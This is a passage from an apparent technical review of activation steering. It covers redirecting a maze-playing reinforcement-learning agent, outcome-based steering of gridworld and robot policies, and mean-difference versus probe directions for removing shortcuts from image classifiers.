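With an offset of +4.8, the agent prefers the green key as strongly as it normally prefers the blue one. The researcher suggests that it is harder to steer the agent to the red key because red was always the last key in training. The gem came even later than the red key, and no offset in conv4a brought the agent to it in more than 3% of trials.

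A convolutional layer ends its calculation by adding a fixed number, the bias, to each channel. Adding 4.8 to the layer's output is therefore the same as raising all its biases by 4.8. The edit contains no information about the maze, and it preserves all differences between positions at that layer, which may be why the agent can still find its way.

The researcher reasons that activations are strongly negative early in the game and rise as the agent collects keys, so a positive offset imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone. An offset of +4.8 is a plausible size because it is about 40% of the total rise in channel 18. But if this explanation is right, a larger positive offset should send the agent to the red key and then the gem, but in conv4a the agent goes to the red key only with a negative offset. The researcher is unsure why and mentions a possible "wraparound effect". The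 results in conv2a fit the explanation better, because an offset of +0.30 sends the agent to the red key and +0.40 increases its visits to the gem.

The offset works wherever the green key is, so unlike the cheese vector, it does not depend on location. That makes it a better candidate for a change of goal, though an agent that wrongly registered the blue key as already collected would behave the same way. The result in conv1a may have another cause. The researcher thinks an edit this early bypasses the learned order because the network has not yet combined its information about targets. The first layer also works directly on the image's colours, so a constant added there might just make the keys harder to recognise.

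The researcher has to search for a useful offset, because nothing in the theory predicts that +4.8 means green in one layer and +0.30 means red in another. He or she calls this kind of steering "somewhat unprincipled". The evidence for transfer is limited to new arrangements of the objects. All the results come from one game and one small network, mostly from one of the 60 versions saved during training. The general pattern of negative activations appears in other versions, but the details of individual channels change between them.

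### The missing comparison with difference vectors

The researcher also tried steering towards and away from particular objects with difference vectors like those of Mini and colleagues, and found them "vastly less effective" than the offset. This is useful as a report of experience, but the published summary of the thesis includes no success rates, coefficients or number of mazes for these attempts. It is therefore unclear how large the gap was, or whether the researcher searched layers and strengths as thoroughly for the difference vectors as for the offset.

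Difference vectors could plausibly do badly here because, like the cheese vector, a vector from one maze would be tied to the object's position, and the objects in the cross maze keep moving. Averaging the vector over all positions would remove the location and leave one number per channel. The four-version recordings from the T-shaped maze already supply the matched inputs needed to compute this average. Testing it against the uniform offset would show whether the network needs a different shift in each channel or just the same increase in all of them.

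Side effects also need better measurement. The researcher reports that the agent more often collects nothing at extreme offsets but that overall collection stays fairly high. Hilton and colleagues measured side effects more thoroughly for a hand-designed edit to their CoinRun agent. They found a direction that responds to buzzsaws, an obstacle in the game, and changed the next layer's weights so that this direction no longer affected it. This is equivalent to removing the direction from the activations on every forward pass. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from enemies moving left stayed at 0.16% and those from enemies moving right went from 0.12% to 0.08%. The edit was selective but incomplete, since making the buzzsaws invisible in the picture raised buzzsaw failures to 32.20%. A second edit, against enemies moving left, was less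 selective. It raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, but also raised failures from enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

A similar breakdown for Heist would count wrong turns and wasted steps at each offset, in addition to the object collected.

### Closing off parts of the maze

The researcher found that the negative activations in each channel follow the corridors and mark the places the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object change abruptly from strongly negative to nearly zero. The researcher calls this spatial gating.

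The researcher clamped the activations to zero in three of the cross maze's four regions. The agent went to the object in the remaining region in 100% of tests, although it could still walk anywhere. When the researcher swapped the objects between arms, the agent avoided the clamped regions whatever they contained. The researcher then removed channels from the edit one at a time and found that clamping 13 of the 32 was enough for a 100% success rate. Leaving out a single important channel from this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

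Clamping controls precisely where the agent goes but does not change how it ranks the objects. Someone who wants the agent to fetch the green key has to know where that key is, which the layer-wide offset does not require. Clamping is therefore closer to the cheese edits in the earlier maze.

The role of the negative values is less certain than the success rate. In Hilton and colleagues' design, every layer except the last also replaces negative values with zero. If this happens immediately after the convolution, the next layer receives 0 whether the activation was −12.6 or 0, so clamping a negative activation to zero changes nothing. The clamp would then have to work by removing positive activations in the same regions, and the negative ones would be a by-product. Alternatively, the Heist network may apply its pooling step first. This step takes the square root of the sum of squares in each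 2 × 2 block, so a strongly negative region would become strongly positive, while a region of zeros would remain zero. Negative activations would then affect later layers. Clamping only the negative values, and then only the positive ones, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Edits outside the normal range

The researcher also clamped one channel at one position in a maze with all four objects. Different values sent the agent to different objects, which seems to support the idea that the channel's level identifies the target. But most of the successful values were well above the channel's 99.9th percentile, a level that fewer than one in a thousand normal activations reach. Training never prepared the later layers for such inputs, so their response may have little to do with how the network normally chooses a target. The researcher accepts this, gives more weight to the results of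 clamping to zero, and adds that the layer-wide offsets also push the network into unusual states.

Edits with difference vectors can also produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports such activations after edits based on mean differences and after reconstruction by sparse autoencoders. It also proves that, in a simple setting, exchanging individual values between natural activations must eventually produce combinations that never occur naturally, even though each value is normal on its own.

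A common way to detect this is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where μ is the average of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If an edit sets both to 1, D is about 1.0. If it sets one to 1 and the other to −1, D is about 4.5, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

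*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, flags an edited activation when D exceeds 2. It labels a flagged edit harmless if it changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference under study, and pernicious otherwise. Both rules need care when applied to steering. The average of D² over natural data equals the number of activations measured together, so for 32 channels a typical D is about 5.7, and the limit of 2 would flag nearly everything. The second rule would label every successful edit outside the normal range pernicious, because steering is supposed to have a large effect. A flagged edit may still be useful, but the flag is a reason to look for more evidence about the mechanism.

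Zero is an ordinary value for the clamp to use, since regions near zero do appear after the agent has collected something. But the network probably doesn't ordinarily produce zeros in three regions while all their objects are still in the picture. One way to avoid such combinations is to restrict the edit to states the network produces naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to natural activations and moves along it, whereas adding a difference vector moves in a straight line that can leave the surface. In Heist, it would be simpler to copy activations from a later stage of the same maze, after the blue key has gone, and compare the agent's choices with those under the offset.

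### What accurate probes did not reveal

Linear probes predict the current target with 96.6% accuracy from conv2a, 99.3% from conv3a and 97.6% from conv4a. Probes for the direction of movement are most accurate, at 67.3%, in the second of the three fully connected layers that follow. The researcher infers that the network first identifies its target and then plans its moves, which would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without ruining navigation. However, probes can already predict direction with 63.6% accuracy from conv3a, so the two stages are not sharply divided.

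The low scores are not good evidence that the information is absent. A probe on the whole of conv1a identified the target only 20% of the time, although individual channels in that layer detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy. The whole layer contains everything those channels contain, so the probe may have failed to learn, or the two tests may have measured different things. The direction probe also scored only 21.1% on the last layer, even though the network computes its action from that layer.

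Even the 99.3% accuracy may have a simple explanation. The keys always come in the same order, so a probe can predict the current target from which keys are still in the picture. Its accuracy does not show that the network uses the same information to choose its target. The researcher discovered by plotting channel averages over time, not from the probes, that activations rise in steps over an episode. This explained why adding a constant could redirect the agent.

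The probes could still help to test the explanation. Adding c to every activation changes a linear probe's score from w·a + b to

w·a + b + cΣwⱼ,

where Σwⱼ is the sum of the probe's weights. If the +4.8 offset really imitates the stage at which green is the target, the target probe should now read green. If it still reads blue while the agent walks to the green key, the probe and the edit depend on different parts of the activations. Using the probe weights themselves as the edit is a separate matter, and attempts to retarget an agent in the game Craftax by means of probes had little success in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

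Sparse autoencoders did not find separate codes for the objects either. The researcher trained five on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels. Replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions preserved almost all of the agent's performance, but single features still redirected the agent to several objects, depending on their level. The researcher takes this to confirm that the network has no specialised code for each target. That conclusion is too strong, because the probes' accuracy means that some directions in the full layer do separate the targets. These autoencoders process each grid position separately, so they could easily miss a direction that combines activations from different parts of the maze.

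## Route choice and robot control when only outcomes are contrasted

In a maze, researchers can easily make matched inputs by deleting the cheese and changing nothing else. Often they don't know which part of the input to change, but they can still see how each run ended and contrast runs with different outcomes. This approach failed in a small gridworld, but more elaborate methods that also sort runs by outcome seem to help robots.

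### A choice between two routes

Poupart and colleagues trained a small network to move from a start square to a goal. It can take a top or bottom route, and the shortest path is four moves either way. The network has no memory and outputs a probability for each move. Without steering, it takes the top route 43% of the time. The aim is to change this preference without damaging navigation.

The team recorded 20 runs and discarded the failures. Runs along the requested route formed the positive group, and runs along the other route formed the negative group. Three of the methods they compared use only the activations of these groups. The first adds the difference between the group means. The second, K-Steer (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Linear Steering*), follows the gradient of a non-linear classifier. The third, COAST (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive Conceptor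 Activation Steering (COAST)*), multiplies the activations by a matrix fitted to the two groups. Policy gradient steering and fine-tuning instead use a reward for the chosen route, and fine-tuning changes the network's weights.

| Method | Top route, when requested | Bottom route, when requested | Path length, top requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
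| Mean difference | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 4.34 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

The mean difference and K-Steer do no better than a random vector. COAST seems to help a little with the top route, but the agent splits its runs about evenly whichever route the team requests, so COAST has weakened the agent's preference without steering it to the requested route.

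### Why the difference vanishes at the fork

At the fork, all runs share one observation o and therefore the same activations h(o):

h⁺ − h⁻ = h(o) − h(o) = 0.

The network gives "up" a probability of about 0.42 and "down" about 0.54, and a random draw then picks the move. The draw happens after the network has finished computing, so the activations don't reflect its result.

A difference averaged over whole runs is not zero. Suppose each run takes four moves, and let t₁, t₂, t₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃ be the activations on the three squares after the start along the top and the bottom. Then

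v = ¼(h + t₁ + t₂ + t₃) − ¼(h + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) = ¼[(t₁ − b₁) + (t₂ − b₂) + (t₃ − b₃)].

The fork no longer contributes to v, which represents the difference between being in the top row and being in the bottom row. Adding v at the start makes the activations more like those of the top row, where the correct moves are right, right and down, so there is no reason to expect it to make the agent go up.

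K-Steer has the same difficulty. Each step gets the label of its run, so the starting activations appear under both labels and the classifier can do no better than even odds on them. It learns only from later squares. But Oozeer and colleagues designed K-Steer to give language models a chosen tone or debating style, and for that purpose it matched or beat averaged difference vectors on three models.

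### Rewarding the action

Policy gradient steering asks how the activations would have to change to make a rewarded action more likely. For runs by the network itself, the vector is

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability of the action a that the agent took, G is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient ∇ₕ log π(a | o) is the direction in activation space that raises the probability of that action fastest.

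Take one run along each route, with a reward of +1 for the top, −1 for the bottom and a baseline of 0. The contribution from the fork is proportional to

∇ₕ log π(up | o) − ∇ₕ log π(down | o) = ∇ₕ log [π(up | o) / π(down | o)].

This direction raises the odds of "up" relative to "down". The two runs have identical activations at the fork, but their gradients differ because each is the gradient of a different output.

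Later moves also contribute, some in the wrong direction, since a successful top run ends with a rewarded move down. Their influence is probably small, because the gradient shrinks as an action becomes certain and the network already makes that last move with a probability of 0.93. At the fork, no action is close to certain, so the gradient is large.

Because the finished vector is the same at every square, it has the small side effect of pushing the agent up where it should go down. When Poupart and colleagues fitted the vector to one run per route, the probability of "up" at the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73. In the top-right corner, where the agent should go down, the probability of "down" fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the agent more often tried to walk up into the wall. These wasted moves probably account for most of the increase in path length.

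Policy gradient steering edits both hidden layers of the network, while the three activation-only methods edit only the second. This difference does not explain the gap, because policy gradient steering still reached 0.81 when the team restricted it to the second layer.

### The missing matched pair

The study did not test matched inputs like those that produced the cheese vector, and its network may not allow any. Fine-tuning adjusts 484 parameters, exactly the number in a network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and four possible moves. The grid has eight open squares, so the input probably marks only the agent's position. If so, no change to the input could indicate that the lower route is blocked. The result is evidence against sorting runs by outcome in a network without memory, but it does not test the maze method.

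The team compared policy gradient steering with contrast methods only in the gridworld. In chess and football, they compared it only with trained adaptations and, in football, a random vector. The chess network imitates players rated around 1500. A vector fitted to 40 puzzles of one tactic, such as forks, multiplied the probability of the correct move in new puzzles by about 1.5, much as fine-tuning did. Adding the vectors for three tactics raised this to about 2.2, so they did not cancel one another.

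In football, a vector fitted to reward completed passes raised them from 6 to about 30 per match for one team. Vectors fitted against one opponent also increased passing against others. The team's average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but it varied too much between matches to conclude that the extra passing caused the drop.

### How COAST filters a robot's activations

Miao and colleagues developed COAST for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, π0.5, uses a large network to interpret the images and text and a smaller one, the action expert, to produce the movements. The team ran each task 15 times, sorted the runs into successes and failures, and recorded activations from one layer of the action expert.

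For each group they computed a conceptor, a matrix that preserves directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the rest:

C = R(R + g⁻²I)⁻¹.

R is the covariance matrix of the group's activations, I is the identity matrix, and g, the aperture, sets how much variance a direction needs to be largely preserved. The component along a direction with variance λ is multiplied by λ/(λ + g⁻²). With g = 0.5, this factor is 0.9 for a variance of 36 and 0.2 for a variance of 1.

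COAST then looks for directions that the success conceptor preserves and the failure conceptor does not:

C_steer = [C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I]⁻¹.

If the success conceptor keeps 0.9 of a direction and the failure conceptor 0.2, the combined matrix keeps 0.73. If both keep 0.9, it keeps only 0.10. The edit blends this matrix with the original activations,

h′ = (1 − β)h + βC_steer h,

where β is usually 0.1 or 0.3. At β = 0.1, the first direction keeps 97% of its size and the second 91%. COAST never adds a push towards success. It shrinks most of the activations slightly and largely spares the directions that vary mainly in successful runs. It also ignores the difference between the group means, which is all that a plain outcome contrast uses, because each covariance matrix measures variation around its own group's mean.

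Smaller activations may explain the even split in the gridworld. They tend to make a network's action probabilities more equal, which would weaken an existing preference and produce more wasted moves.

### Success rates with and without COAST

The table shows average success rates on the simulated task sets LIBERO-10, MetaWorld and RoboCasa. GR00T N1.5 is another vision-language-action model, and Diffusion Policy is a robot controller without the large language component. The random gate shrinks activations by the same amounts as COAST but along random directions.

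| Policy and tasks | No steering | Mean difference | COAST | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.76 | – |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (26 tasks) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | – |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 | – |

COAST beats the mean difference in every row, and the random gate results suggest that shrinking alone is not enough. On three real-robot tasks with 15 trials each, COAST raised π0.5's average success rate by 40 percentage points. However, the largest gains in simulation come from partly trained models. The fully trained π0.5 rarely fails on LIBERO or MetaWorld, so the team used early versions, including one for LIBERO that had completed 2,000 of 30,000 training steps.

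The size of the gains is also uncertain. Miao and colleagues state that they chose the settings on the 15 fitting runs and measured success on 30 new ones, yet they describe several of the per-task results as the best over a sweep of settings. Every steered LIBERO rate for π0.5 is a multiple of 1/15, which would be very unlikely with 30 runs. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the reported success rate. With a true success rate of 0.43 and 15 runs per setting, the best of ten equally good settings would look about 0.2 better than it is. This effect could explain all of the 0.13 to 0.16 gains on RoboCasa, but only part of the 0.33 gain on LIBERO.

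The team also reports that a gate fitted to one task often helps with another, especially when the tasks fail in similar ways. The published gains cannot all be right. The unsteered robot puts the cream cheese and butter in the basket in 60% of runs, and a gate from another task is reported to add 80 percentage points, which would make the success rate 140%.

### Why outcomes may be more informative in robots

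The gridworld argument depends on the random draw coming after the activations, but in π0.5 randomness enters earlier. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of movements over ten steps, so the partly refined sequence passes through the layer that COAST edits. Two runs can therefore have different activations even when the camera images are identical, and those activations can indicate which movements will follow. This is an inference from the design of the two systems, and one could test it by starting many runs from the same scene and fitting COAST to only the first decision.

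The two tasks also differ in what steering has to achieve. Both gridworld routes succeed, so making the activations resemble those from top-row runs does not help the agent choose the top row. A robot makes many decisions in a run, and if its grip is slipping, activations more typical of successful runs might help it recover at its next decision. However, the contrast may partly encode the layout of the scene, because objects start in different places and the successful group may contain more easy layouts.

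Comparing average activations can also miss a sparse autoencoder feature that has the same average in successes and failures but rises and falls differently over time, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SteerAct*. They select one feature by how its activation changes over time and edit it only while the current run resembles earlier failures. With 24 runs per task, success improved by about 10% relative to the unsteered models.

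### Probe directions and matched inputs in robots

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect failure, using at most ten successful and ten failed runs per task. They then used the probe directions to steer a fully trained π0.5 in scenes that differed from those in its training. Average success over 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Their evaluation is more convincing than COAST's because they chose the steering strength on 20 runs and then evaluated it on 150 separate runs.

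It is less clear what the probes found. Subtracting a failure direction should help, but the team chose whether to add or subtract it by trial, switching if success fell steadily as the edit grew stronger. They also labelled steps in a failed run as failure only after the arm had left the region covered by successful runs. The probe therefore learns what a failure looks like once it is under way, which may differ from what caused it. Lei and colleagues warn that a direction can predict failure without helping to prevent it.

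Matched inputs are possible in robots too. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) contrasts activations from normal and altered camera views. For gripper disturbances, it sorts disturbed runs by outcome instead. The robot often succeeds despite the disturbance, so a vector away from all disturbed runs would also steer it away from good behaviour. A matched pair isolates the disturbance, which is useful only if the disturbance makes the robot fail.

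Steering directions can also come from reinforcement learning, which, like policy gradient steering, starts from rewarded actions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the shift that this training produced in π0.5's activations and adds it to the original model. At the best strength for each of three sets of LIBERO tasks, this recovered between 50% and 90% of the improvement from training. On one set, success rose from 82.8% to 88.2% at half the natural size of the shift and fell to 73.2% at twice that size.

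## Matched images against classifier weights in image classifiers

Lei and colleagues warned that a direction can predict a robot's failures without helping to prevent them. This is easier to check with images than in a robot, where nobody knows how the activations ought to change. A researcher can paste a timestamp onto a photograph of a skin lesion, run the network on both versions and record exactly how the activations change. An accurate classifier's weights often point in a different direction from that change, for a reason statisticians working on brain imaging had already explained.

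### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to test what image classifiers rely on, rather than to steer them. Each vector is the direction of a linear probe trained on images with and without a concept. The test reports the share of images with the concept for which a small step along the vector would raise the score of a given class. A share near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence on that score. Later methods use the same vectors to change what a network relies on, so errors in a vector's direction introduce errors into the network.

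High accuracy on the training images does little to rule out such an error. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic regression classifiers for 148 concepts, and all of them classified every training example correctly because the layers had far more activations than there were example images. Many weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and most of them cannot be the concept's direction.

### Patterns and filters

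Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors on a patient's head. The first records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, using weights of (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although it records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

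The same reasoning applies to activations. Let t be +1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it, with equal numbers of each, and suppose that

a = m + tp + ε,

where m is the overall average and ε is everything else that varies between images, uncorrelated with t. The vector p is the pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The two groups have means m + p and m − p, so

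p = ½(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The pattern is therefore half the mean difference. The filter is the weight vector w that best predicts t from the activations. Minimising the average of (t − w · (a − m))² gives Σw = p, or

w = Σ⁻¹p,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the weights away from directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. The filter and the pattern point the same way only if p is an eigenvector of Σ, as it is when all activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, which look for the widest gap between two groups) minimise other quantities, but they have the same incentive to cancel unrelated variation.

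An example with two activations shows how much this can matter. Suppose the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each group both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second activation is unrelated to the concept but still helps with detection, because subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first removes much of the unrelated variation in the first. If the activations are normally distributed, the two directions compare as follows.

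| | Mean difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| Images classified correctly | 84% | 95% |
| Change after a step of length 2 | (+2, 0) | (+1.56, −1.25) |
| Rise in the probe's score | 2.00 | 2.56 |

The mean difference and the probe's direction are 39 degrees apart. Adding the mean difference to the average image without the concept, at (−1, 0), gives exactly the average image with it. The probe's step reaches only 0.56 on the first activation and changes the second, unrelated activation by −1.25. Someone judging the two edits by the probe's score would still prefer the probe's edit.

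Units cause a further problem. Multiplying one activation by a thousand multiplies its entry in the pattern by a thousand, but divides its weight in an unregularised logistic regression by a thousand. Classifier weights also depend on the regularisation strength, while the mean difference has no such setting. Some newer methods don't train a classifier to find concept vectors. *ConEx* (2026), which produces visual explanations of image classifiers, builds its concept vectors from mean differences on the grounds that they are more robust to perturbations than SVM weights.

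### Inserting a concept into an image

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the argument on three kinds of image network: VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They prepared three datasets in which they could switch a concept on and off:

- 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images;
- 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups, with 20% of the images in one group made brighter;
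- synthetic birds in ten classes, where a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defines each class and the other parts are random.

For the first two, a matched pair is the same image with and without the artefact. For the birds, the team replaced the defining part with another chosen at random. The team treated the difference in activations within each pair as the true direction for that image, and measured a candidate vector's alignment as its average cosine similarity with these differences.

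The mean difference aligned better than the SVM weights at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, while the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The trend was the same in the other two networks. Rescaling the activations before training the classifier improved its alignment, but the mean difference still aligned better.

The algebra predicts this result, but the alignment score favours the mean difference. It treats the differences within matched pairs as the truth, and the average of those differences is itself a mean difference. A vector computed from the same pairs would score close to the maximum almost by definition. The result is therefore better evidence that classifier weights deviate from the change caused by an artefact than that the mean difference is the best vector for any particular purpose. Testing the second claim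 requires an outcome other than similarity to a difference between paired inputs.

The concept test described earlier is one such outcome. In the two-activation example, suppose the classifier's output depends only on the second activation, so the concept has no effect on it. The test should then give zero. It does with the mean difference, since (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0. With the probe, it gives (0, 1) · (1, −0.8) = −0.8 for every image, so the concept always appears to count against the class.

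In the synthetic bird images, the network has to use the defining part because nothing else identifies the class. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the share of positive images was from 0.5. The mean difference reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifier weights did not. On ResNet18, every vector reached it. The measure ignores the sign, so a vector that gave the wrong answer for every bird would also score 0.5. The team's sensitivity maps offer some reassurance, because those for the mean difference show positive values on the correct part of the bird.

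### Unlearning a shortcut

A network that has learned to associate timestamps with melanoma uses a shortcut, a cue that works in training for the wrong reason. To remove it, Pahde and colleagues trained each network for ten more epochs with an added penalty,

(∇f · v)²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations and v is the concept vector. The penalty is zero when a small step along v leaves the output unchanged. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the artefact inserted into every one.

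| Network and images | With artefact, before | With artefact, SVM vector | With artefact, mean difference | Clean, before and after mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| VGG16, bone age | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.76 |
| ResNet18, bone age | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
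| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, bone age | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.74 |

These results are stronger evidence than the alignment scores, because accuracy does not depend on how anyone defines the true direction. The mean difference did better in five of the six cases, most clearly for VGG16 on skin lesions. In that case, an attribution method that divides the network's output among the pixels had assigned 62% of the output to the timestamp. The share fell to 26% with the mean difference and to 55% with the SVM vector.

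On bone age, the SVM vector lowered VGG16's clean accuracy by nine points, while the mean difference didn't lower it at all. On skin lesions, however, the mean difference lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by eight points. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals were correlated with brightness in the one case where the mean difference did worse than the SVM vector. A mean difference has no way to leave such signals intact.

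The advantage nearly disappears for artefacts that were in the skin photographs from the start. When sticking plasters were pasted onto every test image, the mean difference raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, and the SVM vector raised it to 0.78. EfficientNet-B0 had hardly used the plasters, and correcting it with the mean difference lowered its accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79.

### Sixty-four birds on two backgrounds

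*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which nothing in the training labels shows that the shortcut is wrong. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the paper's version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network that classifies the background makes no mistakes in training. The test set shows 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

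To find the background direction, they used 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They subtracted the average activations for the land versions from the average for the water versions, without using the birds' classes. These are true matched pairs because only the background differs.

The team then trained DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, with a penalty on its use of this direction. One version of the penalty is the squared gradient that Pahde and colleagues used. Others multiply the gradient by the activation along the direction, or penalize any change in the output when the background component is replaced with one from a different image. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the last layer.

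This is strong evidence that 64 matched pairs are enough to identify what a network should ignore. The direction is used only during training and the finished network runs without any edit, so the result is not evidence about steering in the usual sense. The team did not test subtracting the background vector from an ordinary network's activations.

Training also creates a difficulty that steering does not have. When the team kept the penalised direction fixed, the network gradually moved its information about the background to another direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they recomputed the vector from the same pairs every 100 steps. Even then, the original direction could no longer detect the background after training with the most accurate penalties, whereas simpler gradient penalties left the background almost perfectly readable from it. A network with frozen weights cannot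 move a concept in response to an edit, although its later layers can still read the concept from directions that the edit missed.

### From the probe to the mean difference

Fel and colleagues also compared a logistic probe directly with the mean difference. They trained a classifier on top of a frozen DINOv2 and fitted both vectors to the same balanced images. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalised the mean difference and about 80% when they penalised the probe.

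To see what lies between the two, they used continuum regression, a family of directions that maximise

R²(v) × V(v)^γ.

R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' component along v, and V is the variance of that component. With γ = 0, only R² matters and the result is the least-squares probe. With γ = 1, the result is the mean difference. As γ grows, the direction turns towards the one in which the activations vary most, whatever causes that variation. In the two-activation example, the probe has an R² of 0.74 and a variance of 0.83, while the mean difference has an R² of 0.50 and a variance of 2.00, so the mean difference has the larger product.

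At γ = 0, worst-group accuracy was 61% with a linear classifier on top and 63% with a non-linear one. As γ increased, accuracy rose quickly, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then declined. The non-linear classifier did about 1.5 points better at γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference, but with 128 test images in each group, this is weak evidence of a real difference. The mean difference is therefore one of several good choices. The least-squares probe did almost 20 points worse than the logistic one, so a result for "probes" may depend heavily on which probe someone trains.

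Part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the direction of the vector. The comparison used a penalty that multiplies the gradient by the activation along v, and the team gave both vectors the same penalty coefficient. For a linear classifier, their analysis implies that the average penalty is proportional to V. In the example, the same coefficient would penalise the mean difference 2.4 times as much as the probe direction for an equal gradient. Repeating the comparison with the plain gradient penalty, which does not depend on V, would separate the two explanations.

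### Edits to a finished classifier

Some studies do change activations while the network runs. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and looked for pairs of activations, one from each of two digits, that lie closest together across the boundary between those digits. The concept boundary vector is the direction most similar to the differences within these pairs. To make the network read a 0 as a 2, Walker pushed the activations of zeros along this vector until the classification changed. This took a smaller push than moving them along the weights of a linear probe, including for zeros far from the boundary.

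The smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer may be imprecise, because it can be an adversarial edit that exploits the classifier without making the activations resemble those of a real 2. Walker acknowledges that the edits near the boundary amount to adversarial examples. The pairs are also not matched inputs, and the comparison leaves out the plain mean difference.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, tested many vectors as edits to the final activations of three image networks: DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. They removed a concept by projection,

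a′ = a − (v · a)v,

where v has length 1. This sets the component along v to zero. An ideal edit would do nothing to images that lack the concept, so the team measured any harm to them, which they call collateral damage. The SVM vector was the best at separating images by concept and overlapped least with the vectors for other concepts. It still caused collateral damage and often did worse on this measure than vectors from sparse autoencoders.

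The SVM's good results don't contradict Pahde and colleagues, because projection places different requirements on a vector. In the two-activation example, the variance within each group is 1 along the mean difference and only 0.22 along the probe, so projecting out the mean difference destroys more unrelated information. Projecting out the probe direction does less damage partly because it leaves some of the concept behind. A new linear classifier still gets 68% afterwards, compared with at most 50% after projecting out the mean difference, which makes the group means coincide.

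LEACE, a method for concept erasure that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two vectors. It uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, this gives

(a₁, a₂) → (0.8a₂, a₂).

LEACE replaces the first activation with the value predicted from the second, which keeps the variation they share. Simple projection would set the first activation to 0. Both methods make the group means equal, so no linear classifier can recover the concept, but LEACE changes the activations less.

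A concept can remain in the activations even when the groups with and without it have equal means. Suppose two activations average zero in both groups but have a correlation of +0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. No weighted sum separates the groups, yet the product of the two activations is usually positive in the first and negative in the second. Fel and colleagues found this kind of encoding when they trained DINOv2 with LEACE applied to the background at the ninth layer. A new linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

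### When the mean difference is the wrong vector

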